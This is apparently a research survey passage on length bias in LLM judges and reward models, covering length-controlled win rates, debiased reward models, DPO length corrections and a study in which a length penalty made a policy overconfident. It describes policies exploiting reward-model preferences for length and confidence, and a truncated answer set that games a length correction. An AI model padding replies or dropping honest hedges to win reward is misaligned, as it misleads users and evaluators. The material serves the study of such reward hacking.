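P(m wins) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δlength / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the second, Δlength is how much longer the assistant's answer is, s is the standard deviation of these length differences, and φ is the size of the length effect for that assistant. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. The third term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the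 win rate.

In an invented example, an assistant is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a strength difference of −0.4. Its φ is 0.8, its answer is one standard deviation longer, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, so the total is 0.21 and the predicted chance of winning is 55%. Removing the length term corrects the total to −0.4 and the chance to 40%. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the uncorrected chance would rise only to 59%, because tanh levels off, and the corrected chance would still be 40%.

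Dubois and colleagues tested how easily prompting could change the scores by telling several models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Score | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | Original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Preview | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

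One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Preview's original score by as much as 27 points. The correction removed most of this effect, but concise answers still scored lower, possibly because the correction is incomplete or because those answers left out something useful.

The correction also reordered the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0 to 40.4, while a Mistral model trained with DPO that wrote unusually long answers fell from 34.9 to 30.0. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for length.

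To check the new ranking against people, they compared it with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the users' ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had favored length more than the voters did, because if both had favored it equally, removing the judge's preference should have made the two rankings less alike. The evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.07.

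Chatbot Arena has a similar correction for people's votes, called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced in August 2024. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, then ranks the models by the scores that remain after accounting for those differences. The site's operators evidently thought that users' votes, too, partly reflected style rather than substance.

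Like the length adjustment in Arena-Hard-v2, this kind of regression can remove credit for useful detail as well as for padding. Suppose two assistants each write 200 extra words on half the instructions, and each wins more often on that half. One adds facts that the baseline left out, while the other restates the question and repeats its conclusion. The regression uses only lengths and verdicts, which are the same for both assistants, so it deducts the same amount from each. That deduction is fair to the second assistant but too harsh on the first. To avoid this, the regression would need a separate measure of completeness.

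The correction can also depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If an assistant's answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, few pairs of similar length are available for estimating how it would do at equal length. To show how someone could exploit this, Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had an uncorrected win rate of 3.7%. A simple version of the correction treated the losses as an effect of short length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. The published version limits how large φ can become, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

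Matching is an alternative that doesn't require fitting a curve. Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer from the same length range. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. DPO still raised win rates when lengths were matched, but by less, so some of its apparent benefit came from writing more. Matching measures something slightly different from the regression, because a long answer is compared with a long reference, which usually contains more information than a short one. Under either method, an assistant gets no credit for being more complete because it writes more.

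### Judgements of whole conversations

There is much less direct evidence on whether people or model judges prefer conversations with more turns. Researchers have compared whole dialogues, but usually for other purposes, and they have rarely varied the number of turns on its own.

De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025), in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, generated interviews either with one model writing the whole interview or with two models taking turns as interviewer and candidate. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 then judged which of two interviews was less likely to be AI-generated. Although the prompt included an instruction to ignore length, in a regression the judges slightly favored shorter interviews and more strongly favored those with longer individual utterances.

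This resembles the distinction between turn count and reply length, but the study did not test turn count. It measured interviews in characters and words, and the prompts for both methods aimed at about eight turns per speaker, which left little room for turn count to vary. The generation method is also a likely confounder. With GPT-4o as judge, the two-model interviews won 71% of their comparisons and the single-model interviews won 2%, so any feature that differed between the methods, including utterance length, would appear to affect the verdicts. The judges also assessed how human the interviews seemed, which may not reflect how good they were.

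*Alquist 2.0* (Pichl, Marek and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which real users gave the ratings. Alquist was a chatbot in the 2018 Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for systems that hold casual conversations. The team expected a longer opening to lead to longer conversations. Half the users got an opening with three short exchanges, about their name, their day and their hobbies. The other half got five more, on subjects such as pets and holidays.

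| Opening | Rated conversations | Average rating | Median duration | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three exchanges | 906 | 3.03 | 2 min 54 s | 13.1 |
| Eight exchanges | 883 | 3.01 | 2 min 55 s | 13.1 |

The longer opening did not make conversations longer, so the nearly equal ratings don't show whether users like more turns. The experiment shows that adding material to a script does not always keep people talking longer. Users seem to have spent about the same time with the chatbot whichever opening they got.

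In another test, Pichl and colleagues limited the chatbot to one, two or three pieces of trivia in a row. The average ratings were 3.47, 3.44 and 3.42. The team concluded that less trivia raised ratings, but with about 1,500 conversations per version, a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. They did not report turn counts for this test.

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues comes closer, because it varied the number of turns. Eight models played a doctor in 200 training scenarios, and another model played the patient. Each conversation had eight turns, four of them by the doctor, and the researchers also made shorter versions by cutting it off after two, four and six turns. The same eight models then ranked the conversations, but only against others with the same number of turns. This suited the study's purpose, which was to test whether judges favor their own model's work,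 but it leaves open whether more turns would have earned a better rank.

When the number of turns was fixed, conversations with twice as much text ranked higher in the study, by 1.7 places out of eight when judges saw two turns (the weakest association) and 3.0 places when they saw six (the strongest). At every number of turns, the association was larger than the 1.31 places for single answers, so a preference for longer replies seems to carry over to judgements of whole conversations, at least among model judges. As with single answers, some of the extra text may have been useful, since a doctor who asks more questions in one message may also be more thorough.

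The number of turns also changed which model looked best. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first when judges saw two turns and last when they saw eight, so comparing opening replies can be a poor way to predict the quality of the conversation that follows.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) similarly argue for comparing whole conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. When a user's request lacks a detail, an assistant can either answer at once or ask for the detail. An annotator who sees only the assistant's reply cannot tell which is better, because that depends on what the user says next and how the assistant uses it. Lang and colleagues therefore collect a single preference between two complete conversations that started from the same situation.

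The experiment used a model teacher and a simulated student. Gemini Ultra compared pairs of lessons in place of human annotators, and the teacher learned from those comparisons. Gemini Ultra also judged the results, preferring this teacher to one trained on individual replies 72% of the time for a model with 770 million parameters and more than 90% of the time for one with 3 billion. The main results are win rates, with no analysis of how many turns the preferred lessons had.

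The judge's instructions could still have favored longer lessons. They described a good lesson as one with clear and enthusiastic explanations, encouragement to ask questions and active participation by the student, and they explicitly excluded whether the student had understood the topic. A teacher who gets the point across in three turns has fewer chances to show these qualities than one who takes twelve. It is unknown whether the judge rewarded additional turns.

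The training objective contains a small incentive in the other direction. The preference arrives only once, at the end, so an additional turn does not earn a reward of its own. The KL penalty, however, adds up over the turns:

objective = chance of being preferred − α × (sum of the KL divergences at each turn)

If the penalty is 0.01 per turn, a lesson with four more turns has to win 4 percentage points more often to make up for it. If the judge even moderately prefers longer lessons, that preference could easily outweigh the penalty.

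### A matched test of turn count

A direct test would compare conversations that reach the same outcome in different numbers of turns. In the flight example from the beginning, every version would have to tell the user the same four facts and end with the flight canceled. Writers could prepare four versions:

| | 240 tokens in total | 600 tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 1 × 240 | 1 × 600 |
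| Four replies | 4 × 60 | 4 × 150 |

People and judge models would each compare pairs of these versions, in random order and with ties allowed, across several hundred tasks. The longer versions would add only pleasantries and repetition, so that the information stays the same.

All four versions are necessary because changing the number of turns while keeping the total fixed also changes the length of each reply. One way to separate the two is to estimate both effects together, where Δ is the difference between the two conversations:

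log-odds of preference = a · Δlog(turn count) + b · Δlog(reply length)

Suppose the number of turns has no effect on a judge's choices (a = 0), but the judge has a length bias of b = 0.3. If it compares four 60-token replies with one 240-token reply, the log-odds of choosing the four-reply version are 0.3 × log(60/240), or about −0.42, so the judge would choose it only about 40% of the time. A researcher who tested only this pair might wrongly conclude that the judge prefers fewer turns. The 600-token versions make it possible to estimate b separately from a.

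To detect a 55–45 preference with 80% power, the test would need about 780 comparisons without ties, roughly a third of the number that Mikhailov and colleagues collected for single replies. Preparing the conversations would be harder, because splitting one reply into four requires three more user messages that sound natural without adding new requests or showing impatience.

People who read transcripts may penalize extra turns less than users would, because they can read three more turns in a few seconds, while the user had to type a message and wait each time. A judge model, which only ever reads, may penalize them even less. Researchers could measure this difference by having some people hold the conversations themselves, with an assistant randomly assigned to answer all at once or step by step.

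An even split would also mean something different for turn count than for reply length. When a user only wants to cancel a flight, three unnecessary turns make the service worse, so even evaluators with no preference would be giving too little weight to the user's time. In tutoring or casual conversation, the exchange may be part of what the user wants, and a preference for more turns could be reasonable. The test would therefore have to include both kinds of task and report their results separately.

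## Reward models rebuilt to ignore length

Useful detail and padding both make a reply longer, so a reward model must tell them apart to ignore only the padding. Singhal and colleagues tried discarding comparisons until longer and shorter replies won equally often, but this usually reduced accuracy. Later work has focused on the reward model itself, the scores it produces, or the loss used in DPO. These methods rest on different assumptions about how much of the preference for long replies is bias.

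### Two scores, one of them discarded

An ordinary reward model ends in a layer, called a head, that turns its internal representation of a reply into one number. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, added a second head to take up the effect of length. Shen and colleagues had earlier used a small model to learn the bias and a larger one to learn quality, whereas ODIN does both in one model. Training has four steps:

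1. Add the quality score r_Q to the length score r_L, and fit the sum to the human choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Add a second loss, |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length), over each batch of replies. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score tracks length perfectly and the quality score has no linear relation to it.
3. Penalize overlap between the weights of the two heads, so that they draw on different parts of the representation.
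4. Discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q alone.

If an annotator chose a long reply mainly because it looked thorough, the length score might favor that reply by 0.5 while the quality score favors the shorter one by 0.1. The sum still favors the long reply, as the annotator did, but the policy receives only the quality score, so it isn't rewarded for copying the length.

Chen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The volunteers preferred the longer reply in 66% of the test pairs.

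| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, longer reply preferred | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, shorter reply preferred | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanished, and accuracy fell by less than one point. However, the last two rows imply that ODIN still chose the longer reply in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the annotators. One possible reason is that the second loss measures correlation across replies to many different prompts. That correlation can be zero even if the longer of two replies to the same prompt usually scores higher.

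Chen and colleagues compared policies whose replies had similar average lengths, so that a judge's preference for long replies could not decide the result. Eight college students rated replies to 60 prompts. They preferred the policies trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, and the difference was largest at 260 tokens, the greatest length tested. Raising the KL penalty also kept replies short, but a GPT-4 judge rated those replies lower.

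### Subtracting a length curve from finished scores

Retraining is impossible for a developer who has only a reward model's scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the length effect from a batch of scored replies and subtract it. They split the score of a reply x into two parts:

r(x) = r\*(x) + b(length(x))

Here r\* is the corrected score and b is a bonus that depends only on length. To separate them, Huang and colleagues assume that replies of different lengths are equally good on average, so any systematic rise in score with length belongs to b. They also assume that b changes gradually with length and that the batch contains enough replies of each length to estimate it.

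The simplest version subtracts the average score of replies of similar length. Here are six invented replies:

| Reply | Characters | Score | Average at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 200 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| C | 200 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| D | 800 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| E | 800 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| F | 800 | 1.1 | 0.9 | +0.2 |

D scores 0.2 higher than C before the correction and 0.4 lower after it, because C is good for a short reply and D is poor for a long one. The correction also erases F's lead of 0.6 over C. If F scored higher because it answered the question more completely, the correction has removed credit that F deserved.

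Real replies rarely fall into such neat groups, so the full method uses locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of replies of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and uses that line to estimate the expected score. It then reduces the weight of replies far from the fit and repeats the process several times. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

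Across 33 reward models, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose by an average of 3.1 percentage points, with changes ranging from a loss of about one point to a gain of 9.2. Huang and colleagues also used the scores to pick the best and worst of five replies to each prompt, then trained two assistants on these pairs with DPO. The next table shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, with average reply length in characters in brackets, for one of the two reward models they used.

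| Scores used for training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.9% (1,967) | 47.0% (1,521) |
| Original | 41.8% (2,404) | 62.8% (2,365) |
| Minus 0.001 per character | 50.0% (1,989) | 67.5% (1,491) |
| Local regression | 51.4% (1,867) | 69.5% (1,798) |

A fixed penalty per character provides most of the improvement over the original scores, but the regression has the advantage of adapting to each reward model's scale. The fixed penalty was too small to make any difference for Eurus-RM-7B. When Huang and colleagues prompted assistants to be concise or detailed, the resulting variation in the assistants' win rates was 37.8% with or without the penalty. The regression reduced it to 11.8%.

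The method's main assumption fails where longer replies really are better. Huang and colleagues therefore allow for a constant that controls how much of the estimated bonus to subtract. In the example, subtracting half the bonus would still put C 0.1 ahead of D and would leave F 0.3 ahead of C. The right constant can't be worked out from the scores alone. The next section covers a 2026 re-test of the method.

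### Rewriting replies to change one thing at a time

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead change the training examples. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant. The first changes only the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. The second changes the content at the same length, for example by removing details or substituting wrong ones. A separate classifier checked whether each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

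The variants first serve to find comparisons that length decided. Suppose a reward model prefers a long reply A to a short reply B. If it switches to B once a rewrite has cut A to B's length without changing its content, length probably determined the original preference. Kim and colleagues calculate a flip ratio for each pair:

F(A, B) = reversed preferences / comparisons with rewritten replies

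If four of six rewrites reverse the preference, the ratio is 0.67. Kim and colleagues treat a pair as length-biased if its ratio is above 0.5, and 47% of pairs were length-biased with the reward model they used for the test.

For each such pair, they add training comparisons in which B beats the shortened A, which teach the reward model to stop relying on length. They also add comparisons in which A beats a version of itself with the same length but worse content, so that the model has differences in content to learn from instead.

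The first kind of label has a weakness, because it comes from the reward model's own scores at equal length, and no person judged B better than the shortened A. Kim and colleagues assume that these scores reflect content, but a reward model might also score B higher for its tone or its bullet points, and the new training would then strengthen that tendency.

The test used Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter reply. The original reward model agreed with people on 25% of these pairs, and full retraining on the new comparisons raised this to 49%. Guessing would give 50%, so the retrained model no longer systematically favored the reply people had rejected, but it still could not reliably identify the one they preferred. Its average accuracy on the first version of RewardBench was also close to chance, at 51%, compared with 49% before retraining.

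The policy's win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat still rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, even though its replies were 45% shorter than those of a policy trained with the original reward model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Better recognition of content probably doesn't explain this gain, because the reward model's accuracy was poor. Removing a strong push towards wordiness may have been enough to produce it.

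Kim and colleagues also rebuilt ODIN on the same 3-billion-parameter base model. The policy trained with it won 11.3% of comparisons, down from 25.7% for the starting model. ODIN may need a stronger base model or more careful tuning than it had in this test.

### Comparing two prompts for the same reply

A reward model's judgments should depend on the question, so Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing or replacing it in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. One reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, matched human preferences in 63.0% of comparisons when given the right prompt, 62.2% when the words "empty prompt" replaced the question, and 60.6% when the replies appeared under an unrelated question. People had preferred the longer reply in about 60% of pairs, so always choosing the longer reply would have been nearly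 as accurate.

The same reward models could not distinguish replies that obeyed a length instruction from those that did not. Given two adequate replies, only one of which met a stated word limit, they chose correctly about half the time. Training on ordinary comparisons with length limits added to the prompts quickly fixed this, but made the models worse at judging quality.

Cai and colleagues therefore hold the reply constant and compare two prompts. For a preferred reply y_w, they write a version of the prompt, x₁, with a length limit that the reply breaks. For a rejected reply y_l, they write a version, x₂, with a limit that it meets. The reward model then learns two preferences:

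P(x preferred to x₁, given y_w) = logistic[ r(x, y_w) − r(x₁, y_w) ]

P(x₂ preferred to x, given y_l) = logistic[ r(x₂, y_l) − r(x, y_l) ]

If the preferred reply has 180 words, x₁ might add "answer in 100 words or less" to the question. The reply should then score lower with x₁ than with the original question. If the rejected reply has 120 words, x₂ might set a limit of 150, and the reply should score higher with x₂. With the original question, the first comparison also pushes the preferred reply's score up, and the second pushes the rejected reply's score down.

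A constant bonus per token cancels out of both formulas because the two sides contain the same reply. These comparisons therefore cannot teach a reward model to favor length or directly remove a bonus it has learned elsewhere. Cai and colleagues train on them together with the original comparisons, which can still teach such a bonus, so any reduction in length bias must come indirectly. They suggest that a model that learns to treat length as an explicit requirement will rely on it less as a hidden sign of quality.

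In experiments, the resulting reward models outperformed both ordinary ones and ODIN across several model families. A version for DPO won the most quality comparisons and produced shorter replies than the alternatives. The design suits assistants that have to follow length instructions, because the reward model can still take length into account when the user asks for a particular length.

### Length effects that bend or depend on the prompt

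A fixed penalty per token is correct only if each extra token adds the same amount to the score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found instead that scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off and in some cases fell slightly.

If a reward model added 0.01 points for each of the first 100 tokens, a 300-token reply would gain 1 point from its length. A penalty of 0.01 points per token would subtract 3 points, leaving the reply's score 2 points lower than its quality deserved. A smaller penalty would be fairer to long replies but would not fully remove the bonus from short ones.

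Zhao and colleagues train an ordinary reward model first, so that it picks up the bias, and then add a small network f that predicts the score from length alone. The two take turns, eight training steps at a time:

- The small network adjusts its curve to maximize |corr(r, f(length))|, with the reward model held fixed.
- The reward model minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss plus |corr(r, f(length))|, with the curve held fixed.

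The small network keeps finding whatever relation to length remains, and the reward model learns to remove it. Using the correlation with f instead of with length itself lets the method detect nonlinear relations.

Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to relabel 8,000 comparisons for DPO. Training a Qwen model on their reward model's labels instead of the ordinary reward model's cut its average reply from 254 tokens to 174 and raised its length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. For a Gemma model, the average reply fell from 267 tokens to 189 and the win rate rose from 57.4% to 59.5%. ODIN's length-controlled win rates exceeded the ordinary reward model's by less than one percentage point in both cases.

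The curve is the same for every question, even though the right length varies. Bu and colleagues' adaptive method, also from 2025, uses a prompt analyzer to adjust the reward's weighting for each prompt. It does not assume that length and quality are unrelated, but it depends on the analyzer correctly identifying when length matters.

Later work treats length as one of several biases. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) replaces correlation with a measure from information theory and compares the resulting method with several earlier ones, including Bu and colleagues'. Its policy had the best length-controlled win rate, but not the best uncorrected win rate.

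*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, from April 2026, describes a method that intervenes when the reward model scores a reply, without retraining it. Besides length, the method measures the number of paragraphs, bold passages and exclamation marks, and how much of a reply's wording also appears in the question. These features often occur together, so it makes sense to address them together. A reward model that no longer favors long replies might still favor replies with many paragraphs, and a policy trained on it could become wordy again.

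The March 2026 study *One Bias After Another* edits the reward model's internal representation with a technique called probe nulling. A probe is a simple model that learns to read a property, such as length, from that representation. If the probe finds the property along a direction v of length 1, nulling removes the part of the representation h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The newer reward models in the study scored padded mathematics solutions too low, and a length penalty would have made this worse. Nulling makes the score less sensitive to length in either direction. In these tests, it closed the gap between concise and padded solutions without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

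### Correcting DPO, which has no reward model to repair

DPO has no separate score to correct, only the implicit reward β · log(π/π_start). The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

implicit reward = β × Σ log[ π(token) / π_start(token) ]

Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy makes each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it, about 2% more probable than the reference model does. Each token then adds roughly 0.02 to the sum of log-probability ratios, so a 100-token reply has an implicit reward of 0.2 and a 300-token reply has 0.6. When the longer reply won the comparison, the policy can widen the margin with small changes to many tokens. Small changes can also add up to lower the reward of a long reply that lost, but in most preference data the longer reply wins more often.

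Park and colleagues proposed a correction in 2024, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. It follows from adding a charge of α per token to the usual training objective:

average of [ r(x, y) − α · length(y) ] − β · KL

The best policy has the same form as before, with the charge included:

π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · e^((r(x, y) − α · length(y))/β)

Solving for the reward gives:

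r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ] + α · length(y) + a term that depends only on x

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the last term. With m for the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected reply, the loss becomes:

loss = −log logistic[ m + α · (length(y_w) − length(y_l)) ]

The length term changes how much each comparison affects the policy. Before training, m is zero because the policy and the starting model are identical, so ordinary DPO gives every comparison a weight of 0.5. With α at 0.01, a preferred reply that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 inside the brackets and reduces the weight to 0.27. If the preferred reply is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. At this length difference, a comparison won by the shorter reply therefore has almost three times the weight of one won by the longer reply.

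*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) applies a similar length penalty when a model trained with DPO labels new comparisons for its own next round of training. Without the penalty, the winning replies were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, and each round would have trained the policy to write longer replies. With a penalty of 0.023 per character, the winning replies were on average 21 characters shorter.

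The size of the effect has varied. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), the best setting for Park and colleagues' term shortened replies by only about 6% over repeated rounds of DPO, with little change in the AlpacaEval score. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports a much stronger effect in models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, where the term removed 77% to 89% of the extra length that DPO had added. But it overcorrected, and the policies ended up preferring the shorter reply in pairs that differed in length.

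Other methods change the sum over tokens. SamPO, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same number of terms in both sums, even when one reply is longer. In the *BA-DPO* experiments, however, models trained with SamPO wrote longer replies than models trained with ordinary DPO.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen also proposed in 2024, drops the starting model from the formula and divides by length:

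loss = −log logistic[ β · log π(y_w | x) / length(y_w) − β · log π(y_l | x) / length(y_l) − γ ]

The constant γ sets a margin by which the preferred reply should win. Without the starting model, the division is essential, because each token's log-probability is negative and a longer reply almost always has a lower total. For example, 100 tokens averaging −0.9 total −90, while 300 tokens averaging −0.8 total −240. The short reply has a much higher total, although the policy assigns the long reply's tokens a higher log-probability on average.

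Dividing by length removes this effect of the token count, but not the effect of the annotators' preferences. If annotators mostly chose longer replies, SimPO still makes the tokens in those replies more probable, including the tokens that continue a reply where a shorter one would have stopped.

### What accuracy is lost when length was informative

Ignoring length should make a reward model less accurate, because length helps predict which reply people choose. Zhao and colleagues' results show where this loss occurs, using test pairs in which people had preferred the longer reply 58% of the time.

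| Reward model | Accuracy, longer reply preferred | Accuracy, shorter reply preferred | Accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen, fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma, fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The correction lowered accuracy by 7 and 12 points where people preferred the longer reply, and raised it by 9 and 19 points where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. These figures imply that the ordinary models chose the longer reply in roughly 65% and 69% of pairs, and the corrected models in about 57% and 54%. The correction therefore brought both models closer to the rate at which annotators preferred the longer reply, a change that overall accuracy does not show.

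This result is much better than the one from balancing the WebGPT data, probably because the Qwen and Gemma models had learned more signs of quality besides length.

Even a good reward model predicts preferences less accurately when it ignores length, if length carries information that the model cannot get from the content. Suppose the content of two replies gives the shorter one a 55% chance of being preferred, but people choose the longer of two replies 60% of the time for reasons that the model cannot infer from the content. Together, these give the longer reply about a 55% chance, so a model that ignores length would pick the shorter reply and be right only about 45% of the time. If people chose the longer reply because it contained a detail that the model overlooked, the model has become a worse judge of quality. If they mistook length for thoroughness, the model may be a better guide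 to what helps them, even though it predicts their choices less accurately.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer more detailed replies and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and score may not be zero. *One Bias After Another* sets a narrower target, that padding alone should not make a wrong answer win. This target requires an independent measure of quality, which is hard to obtain for advice or an essay.

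*BA-DPO* estimates the size of the length bias during training instead of assuming it. Its estimates were 18% to 30% lower than if every win by a longer reply were counted as bias, so the method left some of the preference for length in place. The paper could not establish whether this was the right amount. In the 8-billion-parameter experiments, the judge gave higher scores to methods with longer average replies. BA-DPO scored 6.1 and ordinary DPO 6.5, which might reflect lost quality or only the judge's preference for longer replies.

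## A length penalty that produced overconfidence

A correction for length bias can shorten replies as intended and still make an assistant worse in a way its developers did not measure. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this failure reward bias substitution. A developer stops the reward from favoring one irrelevant feature, and training then pushes harder on another feature the reward model favors. They produced an example by adding a length penalty to an otherwise standard training run.

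### Twelve training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model with 3 billion parameters. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer reward models that scored padded mathematics solutions lower, supplied the scores. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, drawing four replies per prompt and limiting each to 256 tokens. The reward was:

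reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

They tried three penalty strengths, λ = 0, 4 and 8, and ran each with four random seeds. A 200-token reply loses nothing at λ = 0, 8 points at λ = 4 and 16 points at λ = 8. Because GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, only differences in length matter. At λ = 8, a 200-token reply must score 1.6 points higher than a 180-token reply before the penalty to end up with the same reward.

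The researchers then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on 1,000 open-ended general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA question, the model gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the answer against the reference.

| | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
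| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped into ten confidence ranges.

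With the length penalty at λ = 8, all four TriviaQA measures got significantly worse. Training without the penalty left accuracy, confidence and separation about where they had started, so the penalty caused the decline, not RLHF in general. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for the penalized runs.

The model became overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell and its confidence did not fall to match. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, of which 0.15 came from lower accuracy and 0.04 from higher confidence.

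### Why shorter replies may hedge less

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that hedging takes words. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models can write longer replies when unsure, because they add qualifications and elaborate. A reply might say that a treaty was "probably signed in 1648, although I'm not certain and some sources may give another year". Dropping everything but the date saves perhaps 15 tokens, worth 1.2 points at λ = 8.

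Reward models tend to favor confident replies even without a length penalty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that they give higher scores to replies that state high confidence, regardless of quality. *One Bias After Another* found that they can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Part of this preference may come from annotators, since studies that Lamparth and colleagues cite found that human raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and miss more factual errors in assertive text. With a length penalty, cutting a hedge therefore raises the policy's reward both by shortening the reply and by making it sound more confident.

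This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy. Removing "I'm not certain" from a reply does not change the date in it, and on the TriviaQA test the model states its probability separately, so it does not need to hedge in its answer. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. They suggest comparing replies to the same prompt to see whether stated confidence predicts the reward model's score after controlling for length.

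### Where a correction is checked and where it takes effect

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed collection of prompts and replies, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. The trained policy writes different replies, which make up the policy distribution. For example, a developer might adjust a reward model until length and score are unrelated across 10,000 stored replies. If few of those replies are short, confident and wrong, the developer learns little about how the reward model scores that kind of reply, which training may make common.

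The researchers classify corrections by comparing a policy trained with the correction to one trained without it. They check whether true quality changed and whether any irrelevant feature other than the targeted one shifted.

| Change in true quality | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Same | No effect | Substitution |
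| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality and treating stated confidence as the feature that shifted. The outcome can also depend on whether people or judge models labeled the audit data, because their labels may lead a developer to different corrections.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because length carried real information that the correction removed. A developer can distinguish these causes by applying only part of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If some partial correction gives better quality than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length was probably informative.

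### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the audit distribution can always distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply in the audit set.

The proof uses a simple reward that adds up length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. Only quality matters to the user. The correction removes the length term, and the starting model's replies follow a normal distribution. The effect on either of the other features is then:

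change in the feature's average = −(its correlation with length in the starting model's replies) / β

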